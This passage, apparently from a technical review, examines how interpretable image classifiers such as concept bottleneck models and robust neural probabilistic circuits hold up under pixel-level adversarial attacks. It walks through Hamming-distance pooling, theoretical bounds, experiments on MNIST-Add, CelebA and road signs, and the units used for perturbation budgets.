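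Smoothing gave a more mixed result. At σ = 0.10, PixPNet's vote matched the reference category for 82.9% of images, compared with 81.7% for ResNet, but its average certified radius was smaller, at 0.068 versus 0.103. These two comparisons use different sets of images, so small differences mean little. Still, the results give no reason to expect an interpretable design to make the category prediction more robust.

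### How much of the disagreement do these tests resolve?

Zhang and colleagues are right that separating concept robustness from category robustness removes most of the supposed conflict. But the distinction follows from what the earlier papers measured, so drawing it did not require a generator.

The experiments by Zhang and colleagues do not settle whether the advantage Rasheed and colleagues found is real. Rasheed and colleagues changed the pixels of existing images, while Zhang and colleagues changed how a generator produces new ones. Zhang and colleagues say that their tests do not replace attacks on pixels and that results may differ for real photographs. They also leave out every image on which the two classifiers disagree, which probably removes many images that are difficult for either classifier.

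CBMs also differ in where their features come from. In a sequential CBM, the recogniser learns its features by predicting the concepts, and this training could make the features less sensitive to irrelevant detail. A post-hoc CBM takes its features from a network that has already been trained. It can combine those features differently, but it can't make them more stable. If the category's protection comes from concept training, a post-hoc CBM would not have it.

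A direct test would attack the pixels of sequential CBMs, joint CBMs and ordinary networks with the same layers, using many restarts and several kinds of attack. Until someone runs that test, the evidence that a concept layer makes the category more robust is that models with one led ordinary classifiers by up to 10.7 points under PGD, and adversarial training reversed that lead.

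## Can the category stay right when some concepts are already wrong?

The category can stay right if categories differ in enough concepts and the category predictor uses those differences. With the linear predictors described earlier, the category stays right despite a wrong concept only when its score gap happens to be wide enough. Chen and Zhao designed a predictor that tolerates a set number of wrong concepts. Their model, RNPC (robust neural probabilistic circuit), treats an unfamiliar combination of concepts as a corrupted version of a familiar one. It does not correct the concepts themselves, so a user still sees the wrong ones.

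### How a neural probabilistic circuit scores a category

RNPC is a variant of the neural probabilistic circuit (NPC), which Chen, Yu and colleagues introduced in *Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025). NPC's recogniser outputs a probability for every value of every attribute. For the colour of a road sign, it might output 0.9 for "red" and 0.1 for "blue". To get the probability of a combination of values, such as a red circle with a slash, NPC multiplies the probabilities of the individual values. This assumes that the attributes are independent given the image. Chen and colleagues also assume that the attributes contain everything in the image that helps to identify the category.

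The category predictor is a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that represents the joint probability of the attributes and the category. To find the probability of "no entry" given a red circle with a slash, the program evaluates the circuit once for the attributes and category together and once for the attributes alone, then divides the first result by the second. NPC combines the two stages as

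P(y | x) = Σₐ P(a | x) × P(y | a),

where x is the image, y is a category, and a runs over every possible combination of attributes.

This sum includes combinations that rarely occur in the training data. If an attack makes the recogniser predict blue instead of red, most of the weight moves to "blue circle with a slash". The circuit has little basis for categorising that combination, and it may give "no entry" a low probability.

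### Pooling the combinations near a category

RNPC uses the same trained recogniser and circuit as NPC but combines their outputs differently:

1. List the attribute combinations whose share of the data reaches a threshold γ, and assign each to its most probable category. Call the set for category y V(y).
2. Find the minimum distance d between categories. The Hamming distance between two combinations is the number of attributes in which they differ, and d is the smallest such distance between likely combinations of different categories.
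3. Set the radius r to ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down.
4. Give each category a neighbourhood N(y), which contains V(y) and every unlikely combination within distance r of a member of V(y).
5. Score each category by

Φ(y | x) = Σ_z P(N(z) | x) × Σ_{a in V(z)} P(y | a),

where z runs over the categories, then divide by the total so that the scores add up to 1.

RNPC therefore uses the circuit only for likely combinations. If an attack moves probability to other combinations in the same neighbourhood, all of that probability still counts towards the original category.

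The same radius appears in the theory of error-correcting codes. To send one bit over a noisy line, a sender can transmit it three times. A receiver who gets 1-0-1 concludes that the sender meant 1, because 1-0-1 differs from 1-1-1 in one place and from 0-0-0 in two. In general, if any two valid messages differ in at least d places, the receiver can correct up to ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋ errors. RNPC's likely combinations correspond to the valid messages, and the recogniser corresponds to the noisy line. The rule can correct up to r errors, whether they are random or chosen by an attacker, but a limit on pixel changes does not directly limit how many attributes an attacker can corrupt.

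### One wrong digit, then two

In the MNIST-Add3 dataset, each image shows three handwritten digits, and the category is their sum. Chen and Zhao allow only ten of the 1,000 possible combinations: 637, 968, 024, 305, 551, 743, 276, 412, 190 and 889. No digit appears twice in the same position, so any two combinations differ in all three places, which makes the minimum distance 3 and the radius 1. Any single digit identifies the combination, just as any one copy identifies a bit sent three times.

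Take an image of 6-3-7, whose category is 16, and suppose the recogniser initially gives each correct digit a probability of 0.98. To make the example hard for RNPC, let the remaining probability go to the digits of 0-2-4, whose category is 6. An attack on a digit reduces the probability of its correct value to 0.05.

| Digits attacked | Digits reported | Probability near 6-3-7 | Probability near 0-2-4 | RNPC's category |
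|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6-3-7 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 16 |
| First | 0-3-7 | 0.962 | 0.038 | 16 |
| First and second | 0-2-7 | 0.096 | 0.904 | 6 |

After the attack on the first digit, a user sees the digits 0, 3 and 7 and the sum 16. The category is right, but the explanation is wrong, and its digits don't sum to 16. A predictor that added the reported digits would output 10, which is also one of the ten categories. NPC's output depends on the probabilities its circuit assigns to each category for 0-3-7, a combination that occurs in the training data only through labelling noise, if at all. If the circuit gave category 16 a probability of 0.2 and category 6 a probability of 0.7, NPC would output 6.

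Once the second digit is also wrong, 0-2-7 differs from 6-3-7 in two digits but from 0-2-4 in only one. Pooling now helps the attacker, because RNPC treats 0-2-7 as a corrupted version of 0-2-4.

Two wrong digits do not always change the category. If the attack turns the first digit into a 1 instead of a 0, the recogniser predicts 1-2-7, which differs in two digits from each of 6-3-7, 0-2-4 and 1-9-0. It is one of the 720 combinations, out of 1,000, that belong to no neighbourhood, so RNPC ignores its probability. The neighbourhood of 6-3-7 still has a probability of 0.096 and that of 0-2-4 has 0.019, so RNPC outputs 16 with a probability of 83%.

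The example suggests a guarantee for attacks that affect at most r attributes. The probability of the correct neighbourhood is at least the probability that all the other attributes are correct, however wrong the attacked ones are. With one digit attacked, this lower bound is 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.96. That is enough to preserve the category if the circuit is confident about the likely combinations and each category has only one of them. A category with several likely combinations gets more weight because the formula adds their contributions.

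This tolerance has a drawback, since RNPC can't distinguish a 6-3-7 that an attack has made look like 0-3-7 from a genuine 0-3-7. It would classify both as 16, although the digits of the second add up to 10. Chen and Zhao acknowledge a trade-off of this kind and prove a bound on how far even a perfectly trained RNPC can depart from the true category probabilities. The problem hardly shows in their tests, because they generate images of only the ten permitted combinations.

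### What the bound on NPC proves

Chen and Zhao also claim that NPC's robustness depends only on its recogniser, so adding a probabilistic circuit is "free". They measure changes by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions and ranges from 0 to 1. For example, moving a probability of 0.3 from one category to another gives a distance of 0.3.

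Let p(a) and q(a) be the probabilities of combination a before and after the perturbation, and let c(y | a) be the circuit's probability of category y given a. The proof has four steps:

1. The probability of category y changes by Σₐ (q(a) − p(a)) × c(y | a). The size of this change is at most Σₐ |q(a) − p(a)| × c(y | a).
2. Add this up over all the categories. For each combination, the values of c(y | a) add up to 1, so the total is at most Σₐ |q(a) − p(a)|. Halving both sides shows that the category distribution moves no further than the distribution over combinations.
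3. Change p into q one attribute at a time. Each replacement moves the distribution over combinations by that attribute's own total variation distance, so the whole movement is at most the sum of these distances.
4. Take the worst permitted perturbation for each image, and average over the images.

For example, if each of three attributes moves by 0.05, the category distribution moves by at most 0.15. A category with probability 0.8 then stays ahead of its nearest rival at 0.1, because the rival could overtake it only if the distribution moved by at least 0.35.

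The proof uses only one property of the circuit, that its category probabilities add up to 1 for each combination of attributes. The bound comes from averaging over fixed distributions, so it would hold for any fixed conditional distribution of the category given the attributes, even one chosen at random. A linear predictor has no such bound, because a large weight can turn a small change in a concept into a large change in the category score.

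The choice of circuit can still matter. In the MNIST-Add3 example, a predictor that assigns 0-3-7 to 16 survives the attack on the first digit and one that assigns it to 6 does not, though both satisfy the same bound. Chen and Zhao contrast NPC with ordinary CBMs, whose linear predictors they say reduce robustness, citing Sinha and colleagues. But Sinha and colleagues' attacks held the category fixed, so their experiments are poor evidence about how well a linear predictor protects it.

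The bound becomes uninformative once an attack succeeds against an attribute. In the example, the first digit's distribution moves by 0.93, so the bound allows the category distribution to move at least that far. If the attribute's probability shifts completely, the bound reaches 1, the maximum possible distance.

RNPC's bound instead depends on the relative change in each neighbourhood's probability. In the example, an attack on the first digit raises the probability near 0-2-4 from 0.0012 to 0.038, a factor of about 32. The bound for this image is then about 31, although the category distribution moves by only 0.04 if the circuit is certain of the likely combinations.

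### The comparison based on differential privacy

To compare the two models, Chen and Zhao assume that the recogniser is random and satisfies ε-differential privacy. Here this means that no perturbation within the budget can change the expected probability of an attribute value by more than a factor of e^ε. With K attributes, the probability of a combination can change by at most a factor of e^(Kε). They define α as e^(Kε) − 1 and derive two limits:

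- RNPC's bound is at most α.
- NPC's bound is at most α × (number of possible combinations)/2.

Since the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes, they infer that NPC may be much less robust.

With three digits and ε = 0.5, the value used in the paper's experiment, the limit α is e^1.5 − 1, or about 3.5. NPC's limit is 500 times larger, about 1,740. Both limits are meant to bound a distance that cannot exceed 1, so neither restricts it. For three attributes, α falls below 1 only when ε is less than 0.23.

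NPC's limit is so large because its derivation lets the probability of every combination change by α, even though the probabilities must add up to 1. Under the same privacy assumption, no combination can lose more than a fraction 1 − e^(−Kε) of its probability, and the total variation distance equals the total probability lost. NPC's limit is therefore at most 1 − e^(−1.5), or about 0.78, well below the 3.5 derived for RNPC. This does not show that NPC is more robust, since a more careful derivation could lower RNPC's limit too.

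Chen and Zhao add that both of their limits can hold exactly in the same case, but their example violates the privacy assumption for any ε above 0. It changes the probability of every combination by exactly α. The assumption lets a probability p increase by at most α × p, so an increase of α would require p to be 1 already.

By a second theorem, RNPC's bound is at most 1/c times NPC's, where c is a lower limit on the probability of every neighbourhood for every image. MNIST-Add3 has ten neighbourhoods that do not overlap, so c is at most 0.1 and the theorem allows RNPC's bound to be ten times as large as NPC's. The theorems therefore do not show that RNPC is more robust. The better argument for this comes from counting wrong attributes, and the experiments test how often real attacks stay within the radius.

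### Tests with a budget of 0.11

Chen and Zhao tested the models on four datasets.

| Dataset | Attributes | Categories | Minimum distance | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Add3 | 3 digits | 10 sums | 3 | 1 |
| MNIST-Add5 | 5 digits | 7 sums | 5 | 2 |
| CelebA-Syn | 8 facial attributes | 10 groups | 4 | 1 |
| GTSRB-Sub | Colour, shape, symbol and text of a road sign | 4 groups of signs | 3 | 1 |

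The experiments compared RNPC with NPC, with an ordinary CBM, and with DCR, which applies learned logical rules to the concepts. Every model classified at least 98.5% of the unperturbed images correctly, and RNPC's accuracy was always within about 0.1 points of NPC's.

The attack used 50 steps of PGD against the recogniser. With an infinity-norm budget of 0.11, it reduced accuracy on the attacked digit to almost zero. NPC and RNPC share a recogniser, so they receive the same wrong digits, and any difference in category accuracy comes from how they combine the probabilities. Comparing them with the CBM isolates this effect less well, because the recognisers also differ. NPC and RNPC use a separate network for each attribute, while the CBM predicts all its concepts with one network, so an attack on one concept may disturb the others more easily.

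When one digit was attacked on MNIST-Add5, NPC's category accuracy fell below 40%, while RNPC's stayed above 80%. RNPC's lead over the best of the other models reached 45 percentage points on MNIST-Add3 with one digit attacked and 37 points on MNIST-Add5 with two. In both cases, the number of attacked digits equals the radius. RNPC's lead tended to shrink when the number of attacked digits exceeded the radius, but RNPC stayed ahead. It may have done so because the attack is untargeted, so the wrong digits need not all point to the same rival combination, as with 1-2-7.

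Every model became less accurate as the number of attacked digits grew, even though the budget stayed the same. An attacker with a fixed budget can therefore harm the category prediction more by disturbing several attributes moderately than one severely.

RNPC's failures on MNIST-Add5 also suggest that an attack on one digit affects others. With a radius of 2, RNPC should tolerate the attacked digit and one more error, so when it fails, at least two other digits have probably changed. Each digit in this dataset predicts the other four, so training can reward a recogniser for using the wrong part of the image.

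On CelebA-Syn, where the budgets went up to only 0.05, NPC and RNPC performed almost identically and both resisted the attack well. NPC's circuit may already assign unfamiliar combinations of facial attributes to the right group, in which case pooling would help little.

### Changing the radius

Users can change the radius in RNPC's formula. Chen and Zhao tried every value from 0 to 5 on MNIST-Add5, with the budget still at 0.11. Accuracy under attack was highest at 2, the radius the formula gives, and fell on either side. At 0, 1, 3 and 4, RNPC was still more accurate under attack than the other models, and its accuracy on unperturbed images was almost perfect.

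RNPC does well even with a radius of 0, where it pools nothing, because it still restricts the choice to likely combinations. In the MNIST-Add3 example with the first digit attacked, 6-3-7 has a probability of 0.048 and 0-2-4 a probability of 0.0004, so RNPC still chooses 16. Some of its advantage over NPC therefore comes from discarding unlikely combinations. Pooling becomes essential when the attack is stronger. If the probability of the correct first digit falls to one in a million, 0-2-4 becomes more probable than 6-3-7, and only the model with pooling still outputs 16.

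With a radius of 5, accuracy was 29.9% both with and without the attack. At this radius, every neighbourhood covers the whole attribute space, so the image no longer affects the result. Three of the ten permitted combinations add up to 26, and no other sum is as common, so RNPC should always output 26 and be right about 30% of the time. Because no perturbation changes its output, this model is perfectly robust by Chen and Zhao's measure, which doesn't take accuracy into account.

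### Attack propagation

RNPC lost its advantage over NPC on GTSRB-Sub, the road-sign dataset, where the two performed about equally. Both were more accurate than the CBM and DCR at small budgets, but this lead gradually disappeared as the budget grew.

Chen and Zhao attribute this to attack propagation, in which an attack on one attribute also makes others wrong. Every diamond-shaped sign in the dataset is white, so the recogniser may use the diamond shape to predict the colour. A perturbation that disguises the shape would then change the predicted colour too. At a budget of 0.11, an attack on any single attribute significantly reduced accuracy on the others. The radius is 1, so RNPC's guarantee no longer holds once a second attribute is wrong.

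To weaken these links, Chen and Zhao trained the recogniser on both ordinary images and images with a perturbation aimed at one randomly chosen attribute. For example, a perturbation might make a white diamond look less white to the recogniser while the annotation still says "diamond", so the recogniser has to learn to identify the shape without relying on the colour. After this training, an attack on one attribute reduced accuracy on the others much less. Both NPC and RNPC became more robust and outperformed the CBM and DCR at every budget.

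This result does not show how much pooling helped, since NPC improved as well. The training probably also made the attacked attribute harder to change. Chen and Zhao describe this training only for NPC and RNPC, so the lead these two models have over the other two may come from the training rather than the design.

Attack propagation is a serious problem for RNPC because the redundancy that separates the categories can also cause it. Categories are far apart when many attributes change together from one category to the next. In such data, a recogniser can predict one attribute from the visible signs of another, so its errors under attack tend to occur together.

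### How far apart are real categories?

Chen and Zhao created the necessary distance by restricting the data. If MNIST-Add3 allowed all 1,000 combinations, changing any one digit would change the sum, so the minimum distance would be 1 and the radius 0. The original road-sign dataset also has a minimum distance of 1. To reach 3, they selected some of its signs and merged them into four groups. One group contains eight speed limits, from 20 to 120, so the model can recognise a speed limit without telling a driver what it is. (The group names in the paper seem to be mixed up. The speed limits are under "Direction", for example.)

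The radius also depends on the closest pair of categories in the whole dataset. Two signs that differ only in their text reduce it to 0 for every other sign, even for signs that differ in all four attributes.

Chen and Zhao suggest repeating attributes to increase the distance between combinations. The combinations (0, 0) and (0, 1) differ in one place. If the second attribute appears twice, they become (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), which differ in two. The radius is still ⌊(2 − 1)/2⌋ = 0, so the attribute has to appear three times to raise it to 1. But if the three copies come from the same prediction, one mistake makes all three wrong. More copies do not help, because with m copies one mistake causes m errors, while the radius is less than m/2. Repetition could help if separate networks predicted the copies and made different mistakes, although perturbations often transfer from one network to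 another. Chen and Zhao also suggest adding attributes with new meanings, which is more promising but requires more annotation.

Computation is another limit. NPC evaluates its circuit for all 1,000 combinations on MNIST-Add3 and all 100,000 on MNIST-Add5, while RNPC needs only the ten likely ones for each dataset. This reduced measured inference time on MNIST-Add5 from 16.5 to 8.6 seconds. If CUB's 112 concepts were treated as separate yes-or-no attributes, NPC would have to evaluate about 5 × 10³³ combinations. RNPC avoids most of these evaluations, but in the worst case the number of likely combinations also grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

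PGD tests cannot prove that no harmful perturbation exists within a budget. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) addresses formal proofs of robustness for similar systems, in which a neural network extracts symbols and a probabilistic component reasons about them.

### Recovering the category by correcting some attributes

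When an attack spoils more attributes than the radius allows, a person can still correct some of them. Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, propose a model that uses each correction to revise the other attributes as well. It contains a causal graph, which specifies which attributes influence which others. After a correction, the model combines the recogniser's probabilities with those that the graph implies, by multiplying them as

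(recogniser's probability)^(1 − w) × (graph's probability)^w

and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The weight w was 0.9 in the tests under attack.

Suppose an attacked recogniser reads the second digit of 6-3-7 as 3 with 10% probability and as 2 with 90%. A user corrects the first digit to 6, and the graph then implies probabilities of 80% for 3 and 20% for 2. The combined probability of 3 is 74%, so correcting the first digit also corrects the second.

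The tests used PGD to attack all the attributes at once, on images of two digits and on photographs of faces. In the face data, each of the 32 combinations of five attributes was its own category, so the radius was 0 and RNPC's pooling could not have tolerated any errors. The causal model's category accuracy was relatively low before any correction, but it rose with each correction and was higher than that of the other models, including NPC, for every number of corrected attributes.

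These corrections were always right, because the experimenters took them from the annotations. Real users may do much worse. In the study by Bogani and colleagues, participants changed only a third of the wrong concepts. A wrong correction could also spread through the graph to other attributes.

### Reasoning layers that correct a classifier

Other systems start with an ordinary classifier and use concepts to check its category. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) describes one called KEMLP. A main network classifies a road sign, and weaker detectors identify its shape and contents. Logical rules such as "a stop sign is an octagon" connect the category to these concepts. Each rule has a learned weight, and the system chooses the category that agrees with the most heavily weighted set of rules and predictions.

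Suppose an attack makes the main network predict "stop sign" for a rectangular sign, but the octagon detector correctly finds no octagon. If the main network has a weight of 2 and the rule that stop signs are octagonal has a weight of 3, "stop sign" scores e² and "not a stop sign" scores e³. The system gives "not a stop sign" a probability of e³/(e² + e³), or 73%.

Gürel and colleagues report that, on road signs, KEMLP was more robust than adversarial training and had similar or higher accuracy on clean images. They also prove that adding detectors can make predictions more accurate than the main network alone. The proof assumes that the main network and the detectors make independent errors, given the true category and whether the image has been attacked. A perturbation that fools both the main network and the octagon detector would violate this assumption, much as attack propagation defeats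 RNPC.

*CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) also adds a reasoning component to neural networks, with the goal of certified robustness. Exact inference with its rules is computationally intractable in general, so *CARE* trains another network to approximate it. *COLEP* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) uses probabilistic circuits for the reasoning and outputs a set of possible categories instead of one. It certifies these sets for perturbations up to a stated size.

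Chen and Zhao distinguish RNPC from all three systems because RNPC has no separate classifier to correct. Its attributes have to identify the category by themselves, whereas KEMLP can work with a few attributes, or even shape alone. KEMLP's main network can also override a wrong detector, so the categories don't need to differ in several attributes. But the category depends partly on that network, and the user cannot inspect how that network reaches its prediction.

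## How does the damage grow with the size of the perturbation?

Larger perturbations make more concept predictions wrong, but concept and category errors grow at different rates. In Chen and Zhao's digit tests, the category prediction often survived perturbations that made the attacked concept wrong. It is harder to tell which perturbations a person would notice, and one set of published perturbation budgets has no clear unit.

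### Three meanings of size

An attacker can make an attack stronger in three ways. Raising the norm bound lets each pixel change more. Targeting more concepts within the same bound lowered category accuracy in Chen and Zhao's tests. Running the attack for longer may produce a more harmful perturbation of the same size.

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of giving attacks more computation. They counted computation in queries, meaning forward and backward passes through the network, and measured perturbations by the sum of the absolute pixel changes. Their combination of attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on 8 of 13 hardened classifiers with 4,000 queries, and on all 13 with 12,000.

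Chen and Zhao's PGD attack takes 50 steps of 2/255 whatever the norm bound, so raising the bound doesn't add computation. Even at a bound of 0.11, the attack can reach the edge in 15 steps and use the other 35 to search for a more damaging perturbation. The attacks of Sinha and colleagues stop when they reach the bound, so raising it also gives them more steps. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, Chen and Zhao varied the number of search steps instead of a bound and measured the size of the perturbation afterwards.

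### Damage to the concepts

Sinha and colleagues repeated their attacks at several infinity-norm budgets. They tested the joint model and a hybrid model trained with robust concept learning (RCL), which adds perturbed images to the training. Each cell in the last two columns lists the results in the same order as the budgets.

| Attack, dataset and measure | Budgets | Joint | RCL-Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
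| Erasure, ConceptMNIST: flipped | 10 / 30 / 50 | 53% / 67% / 70% | 18% / 22% / 24% |
| Erasure, CUB: flipped | 0.2 / 0.4 / 0.5 | 65% / 99% / 99% | 23% / 31% / 36% |
| Erasure, OAI: flipped | 10 / 15 / 20 | 62% / 71% / 74% | 1% / 1% / 1% |
| Introduction, ConceptMNIST: introduced | 30 / 40 / 50 | 118% / 140% / 145% | 13% / 22% / 26% |
| Introduction, ConceptMNIST: retained | 30 / 40 / 50 | 96% / 94% / 92% | 96% / 95% / 92% |
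| Introduction, CUB: introduced | 0.2 / 0.4 / 0.5 | 33% / 42% / 47% | 7% / 12% / 14% |
| Introduction, CUB: retained | 0.2 / 0.4 / 0.5 | 92% / 91% / 87% | 61% / 97% / 97% |
| Confounding, ConceptMNIST: Jaccard similarity | 30 / 40 / 50 | 0.38 / 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.55 / 0.52 / 0.51 |
| Confounding, CUB: introduced | 0.2 / 0.4 / 0.5 | 13% / 15% / 18% | 7% / 9% / 12% |
| Confounding, CUB: retained | 0.2 / 0.4 / 0.5 | 31% / 30% / 28% | 61% / 58% / 51% |
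| Confounding, OAI: average change | 10 / 15 / 20 | 0.56 / 0.60 / 0.62 | 0.0019 / 0.0026 / 0.0051 |

Most of the joint model's figures rise quickly and then level off as the perturbation budget grows. Scionis and colleagues define a curve for category accuracy that helps explain this. Each image has a smallest perturbation that changes its predicted category, and the curve shows the share of images for which that perturbation is larger than the budget.

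The same idea applies to concepts. Suppose the smallest perturbations that erase ten concepts are 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.13, 0.16, 0.19, 0.22, 0.27, 0.31 and 0.45. A budget of 0.2 erases six of them, 0.4 erases nine and 0.5 erases all ten. A larger budget adds only the concepts that smaller budgets didn't erase. The curve is steep where many concepts need perturbations of similar size. In the joint CUB model, raising the budget from 0.2 to 0.4 erased about a third of the concepts, so almost none were left to erase at 0.5.

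On OAI, the curve flattens at 74%. It may be impossible to move some knee concepts by the required 2 points without changing the severity grade. The attack may also miss perturbations that would work, so all these rates are lower bounds on an attacker's success rate.

Confounding on CUB levels off much earlier than erasure. At a budget of 0.4, an attacker can erase 99% of the joint model's concepts one at a time, but a single confounding perturbation still leaves 30% of them in place. The category condition probably explains the difference. The predictor can compensate for one missing concept, but as more disappear, it can no longer support the original species and the run ends.

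The RCL model's curves are mostly flatter. Its erasure rate on CUB rose by 13 percentage points over the three budgets, compared with 34 for the joint model. Confounding on CUB is an exception. The share of concepts retained fell by 10 points in the RCL model but only 3 in the joint model, which had already lost most of its concepts at the smallest budget. The RCL model's introduction rates also doubled on both datasets, though from a low base.

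Some of the RCL figures are doubtful, because they differ from the paper's main results at the same budget:

- For erasure on ConceptMNIST at 30, the main results give 18%, not 22%. There, 22% is the figure for a jointly trained RCL model.
- For introduction on CUB at 0.2, the main results give 23% introduced and 97% retained, not 7% and 61%. The pair 7% and 61% also appears under confounding, so it may be a copying error. But 23% doesn't fit the series either, because the rate would then fall to 12% when the budget doubled, although the larger budget permits every perturbation that the smaller one does.

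Even the higher figures are below the joint model's, so the errors affect the shape of the curves more than the comparison between the models.

### Damage to the category

Sinha and colleagues' attacks keep the category fixed, so their experiments don't show how damage to the category prediction grows with perturbation size. Chen and Zhao measured damage to both concept and category predictions under the same perturbations. They attacked one attribute at a time with PGD, at infinity-norm bounds of 0.03, 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 and 0.11. They used smaller bounds, from 0.01 to 0.05, for the faces in CelebA-Syn, which were easier to attack.

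At the largest perturbation bounds, accuracy on the attacked attribute was close to 0% for both digit datasets and the faces. Category accuracy fell less, and the amount varied by model.

| Dataset | CBM and DCR | NPC | RNPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Add3 | Below NPC and RNPC at every bound | Falls well behind RNPC at larger bounds | Highest, especially at larger bounds |
| MNIST-Add5 | Below 40% at 0.11 | Below 40% at 0.11 | Above 80% at 0.11 |
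| CelebA-Syn | Below NPC and RNPC at every bound | High even at 0.05 | Almost the same as NPC |
| GTSRB-Sub | Below NPC and RNPC at small bounds | Loses its lead as the bound grows | Almost the same as NPC |

The category can stay right after the attacked attribute has failed because the other attributes still count towards it. On MNIST-Add5, RNPC tolerates two wrong digits. Suppose the attack always spoils its target and makes each of the other four digits wrong with probability q, independently of one another. RNPC then fails only if at least two of those four are wrong. (This slightly overstates its failures, since three wrong digits do not always change the category.)

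| Chance q that each other digit is wrong | Chance that RNPC exceeds its tolerance |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 5.2% |
| 20% | 18.1% |
| 40% | 52.5% |

When q doubles from 5% to 10%, the risk of a wrong category prediction almost quadruples. The category prediction therefore seems safe at first and then worsens quickly, even though the attacked digit was wrong throughout. Real errors under attack tend to occur together, so the actual curve will differ.

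A CBM with a linear category predictor can show a similar lag for another reason. The category changes only when the concept scores move far enough to close the gap G between the predicted category's score and a rival's. They must move a distance of at least G/‖w‖₂, where w is the vector of differences between the two categories' weights. Sridhar extends this bound to the image. If the concept scores never move more than L times as far as the pixels, measured by the 2-norm, then changing the category takes a perturbation with a 2-norm of at least G/(L‖w‖₂).

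The song sparrow from earlier has a gap of 4. Suppose the model separates it from its rival by only four concepts, with weight differences of 3, 1, 1 and 0.5. The 2-norm of these differences is 3.35, so the concept scores must move by at least 4/3.35, or 1.19, to change the category. Erasing "striped chest" means lowering its score from 1 to below the threshold, a move of just over 0.5. If L is 10, a perturbation with a 2-norm of just over 0.05 might remove the stripes, but none below 0.119 can make the rival win. Sridhar's formula gives only a lower limit on the perturbation needed, and for a deep network L may be so large that this limit is close to zero.

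The category sometimes fails before the concepts do. In Sridhar's own undefended bird model, a move of 0.46 in the concept scores was enough to change the category. That is less than it takes to bring one concept from 1 to the threshold, and spread evenly over the model's 312 concepts, it comes to 0.026 each. His algorithm calculates the move in the concept layer, so this figure does not show how much a photograph would have to change. The attack in *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* changed the photographs themselves, and on CUB it often changed the category without flipping any concept.

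The damage also depends on what the attacker targets. Chen and Zhao's perturbations target an attribute and affect the category only indirectly. When the attacker targets the category itself, the category prediction can fail at tiny budgets. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) tested two ordinary bird classifiers on CUB with AutoAttack. At a budget of 1/255, accuracy fell from 73.7% to 0.15% for one and from 76.9% to 0.05% for the other. These networks have no concept layer, but their results are a reason not to assume that RNPC would keep its 80% accuracy against every attack of that size.

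### Rankings at a single budget

Comparing models at one perturbation budget can give a misleading ranking, because their curves of damage against budget may cross. Scionis and colleagues varied a 2-norm budget on CIFAR10 and found that 17 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reports that 12 of 22 robustness papers from three major conferences gave results for only one budget.

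Sinha and colleagues' comparison of joint and sequential training is limited because they varied the perturbation budget only for the joint model. On CUB at a budget of 0.2, erasure succeeded about 10 percentage points more often against the joint model. At 0.4, it succeeded against the joint model 99% of the time. If the sequential model's rate also approaches 100% at 0.4, the gap nearly disappears, and joint training would make concepts easier to erase only at small budgets.

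### What unit are the budgets in?

Ordinary image files store each colour value as a brightness level from 0 to 255. Researchers often divide these values by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. A common infinity-norm budget is 8/255, or about 0.031, which allows each value to change by up to eight levels.

| Test | Budgets as printed | Brightness levels, if pixels run from 0 to 1 | Brightness levels, if pixels run from 0 to 255 |
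|---|---|---|---|
| Rasheed and colleagues, CUB | 0.0005–0.005 | 0.1–1.3 | – |
| Chen and Zhao, faces | 0.01–0.05 | 2.6–12.8 | – |
| Chen and Zhao, digits and road signs | 0.03–0.11 | 7.7–28 | – |
| Sinha and colleagues, CUB | 0.2–0.5 | 51–128 | 0.2–0.5 |
| Sinha and colleagues, OAI | 10–20 | Impossible | 10–20 |
| Sinha and colleagues, ConceptMNIST | 10–50 | Impossible | 10–50 |

Sinha and colleagues keep pixel values between 0 and 1. On that scale, a perturbation budget of 0.2 is more than six times the usual one, and 0.5 is enough to turn a mid-grey pixel black or white. But their budgets for the other two datasets can't be on that scale.

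The results make more sense if all the caps are in brightness levels while the steps of 0.0001 are on the scale from 0 to 1. An erasure run of 1,000 steps can then move a pixel by at most 25.5 levels. The OAI caps of 10, 15 and 20 would all limit the attack, and its success rate rises with each. The ConceptMNIST caps of 30 and 50 would both be out of reach, and the erasure rates there are almost the same, at 67% and 70%. On CUB, a cap of 0.2 levels would end a run after 8 steps and a cap of 0.4 after 16, so raising the cap could plausibly increase the erasure rate from 65% to 99%. If the CUB caps were on the scale from 0 to 1, they couldn't explain that increase, because erasure would move a pixel by at most 0.1 and never reach them.

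The paper does not state this, and one of its remarks is evidence against it. Sinha and colleagues write that the changes become easier to see at larger budgets, but nobody could see a change of half a brightness level. An attacker couldn't save a perturbation of 0.2 or 0.4 levels in an ordinary image file, because rounding to whole levels would remove it. The remark could still be true of the digits and X-rays.

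### Would a person notice?

The paper on salient information also reports a test of how well people detect perturbations in CUB photographs. The 330 participants saw ten birds, each unperturbed and at budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels, and judged whether each picture had been altered. They did poorly at the smallest budgets, but spotted most perturbations at 4 levels and over 80% at 8. They knew what to look for and saw each bird five times, so a user who isn't expecting an attack would probably notice less.

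Perturbations with the same maximum size can be more or less visible depending on the attack. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a study of attacks on large vision-language models, people identified only 42% of the images perturbed by up to 16 levels and 27.4% of those perturbed by up to 8. In a second test, ten people picked the 20 images that looked most altered from a set of 40. The images came from four attacks, each limited to 16 levels. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and only about 30% from each of two others.

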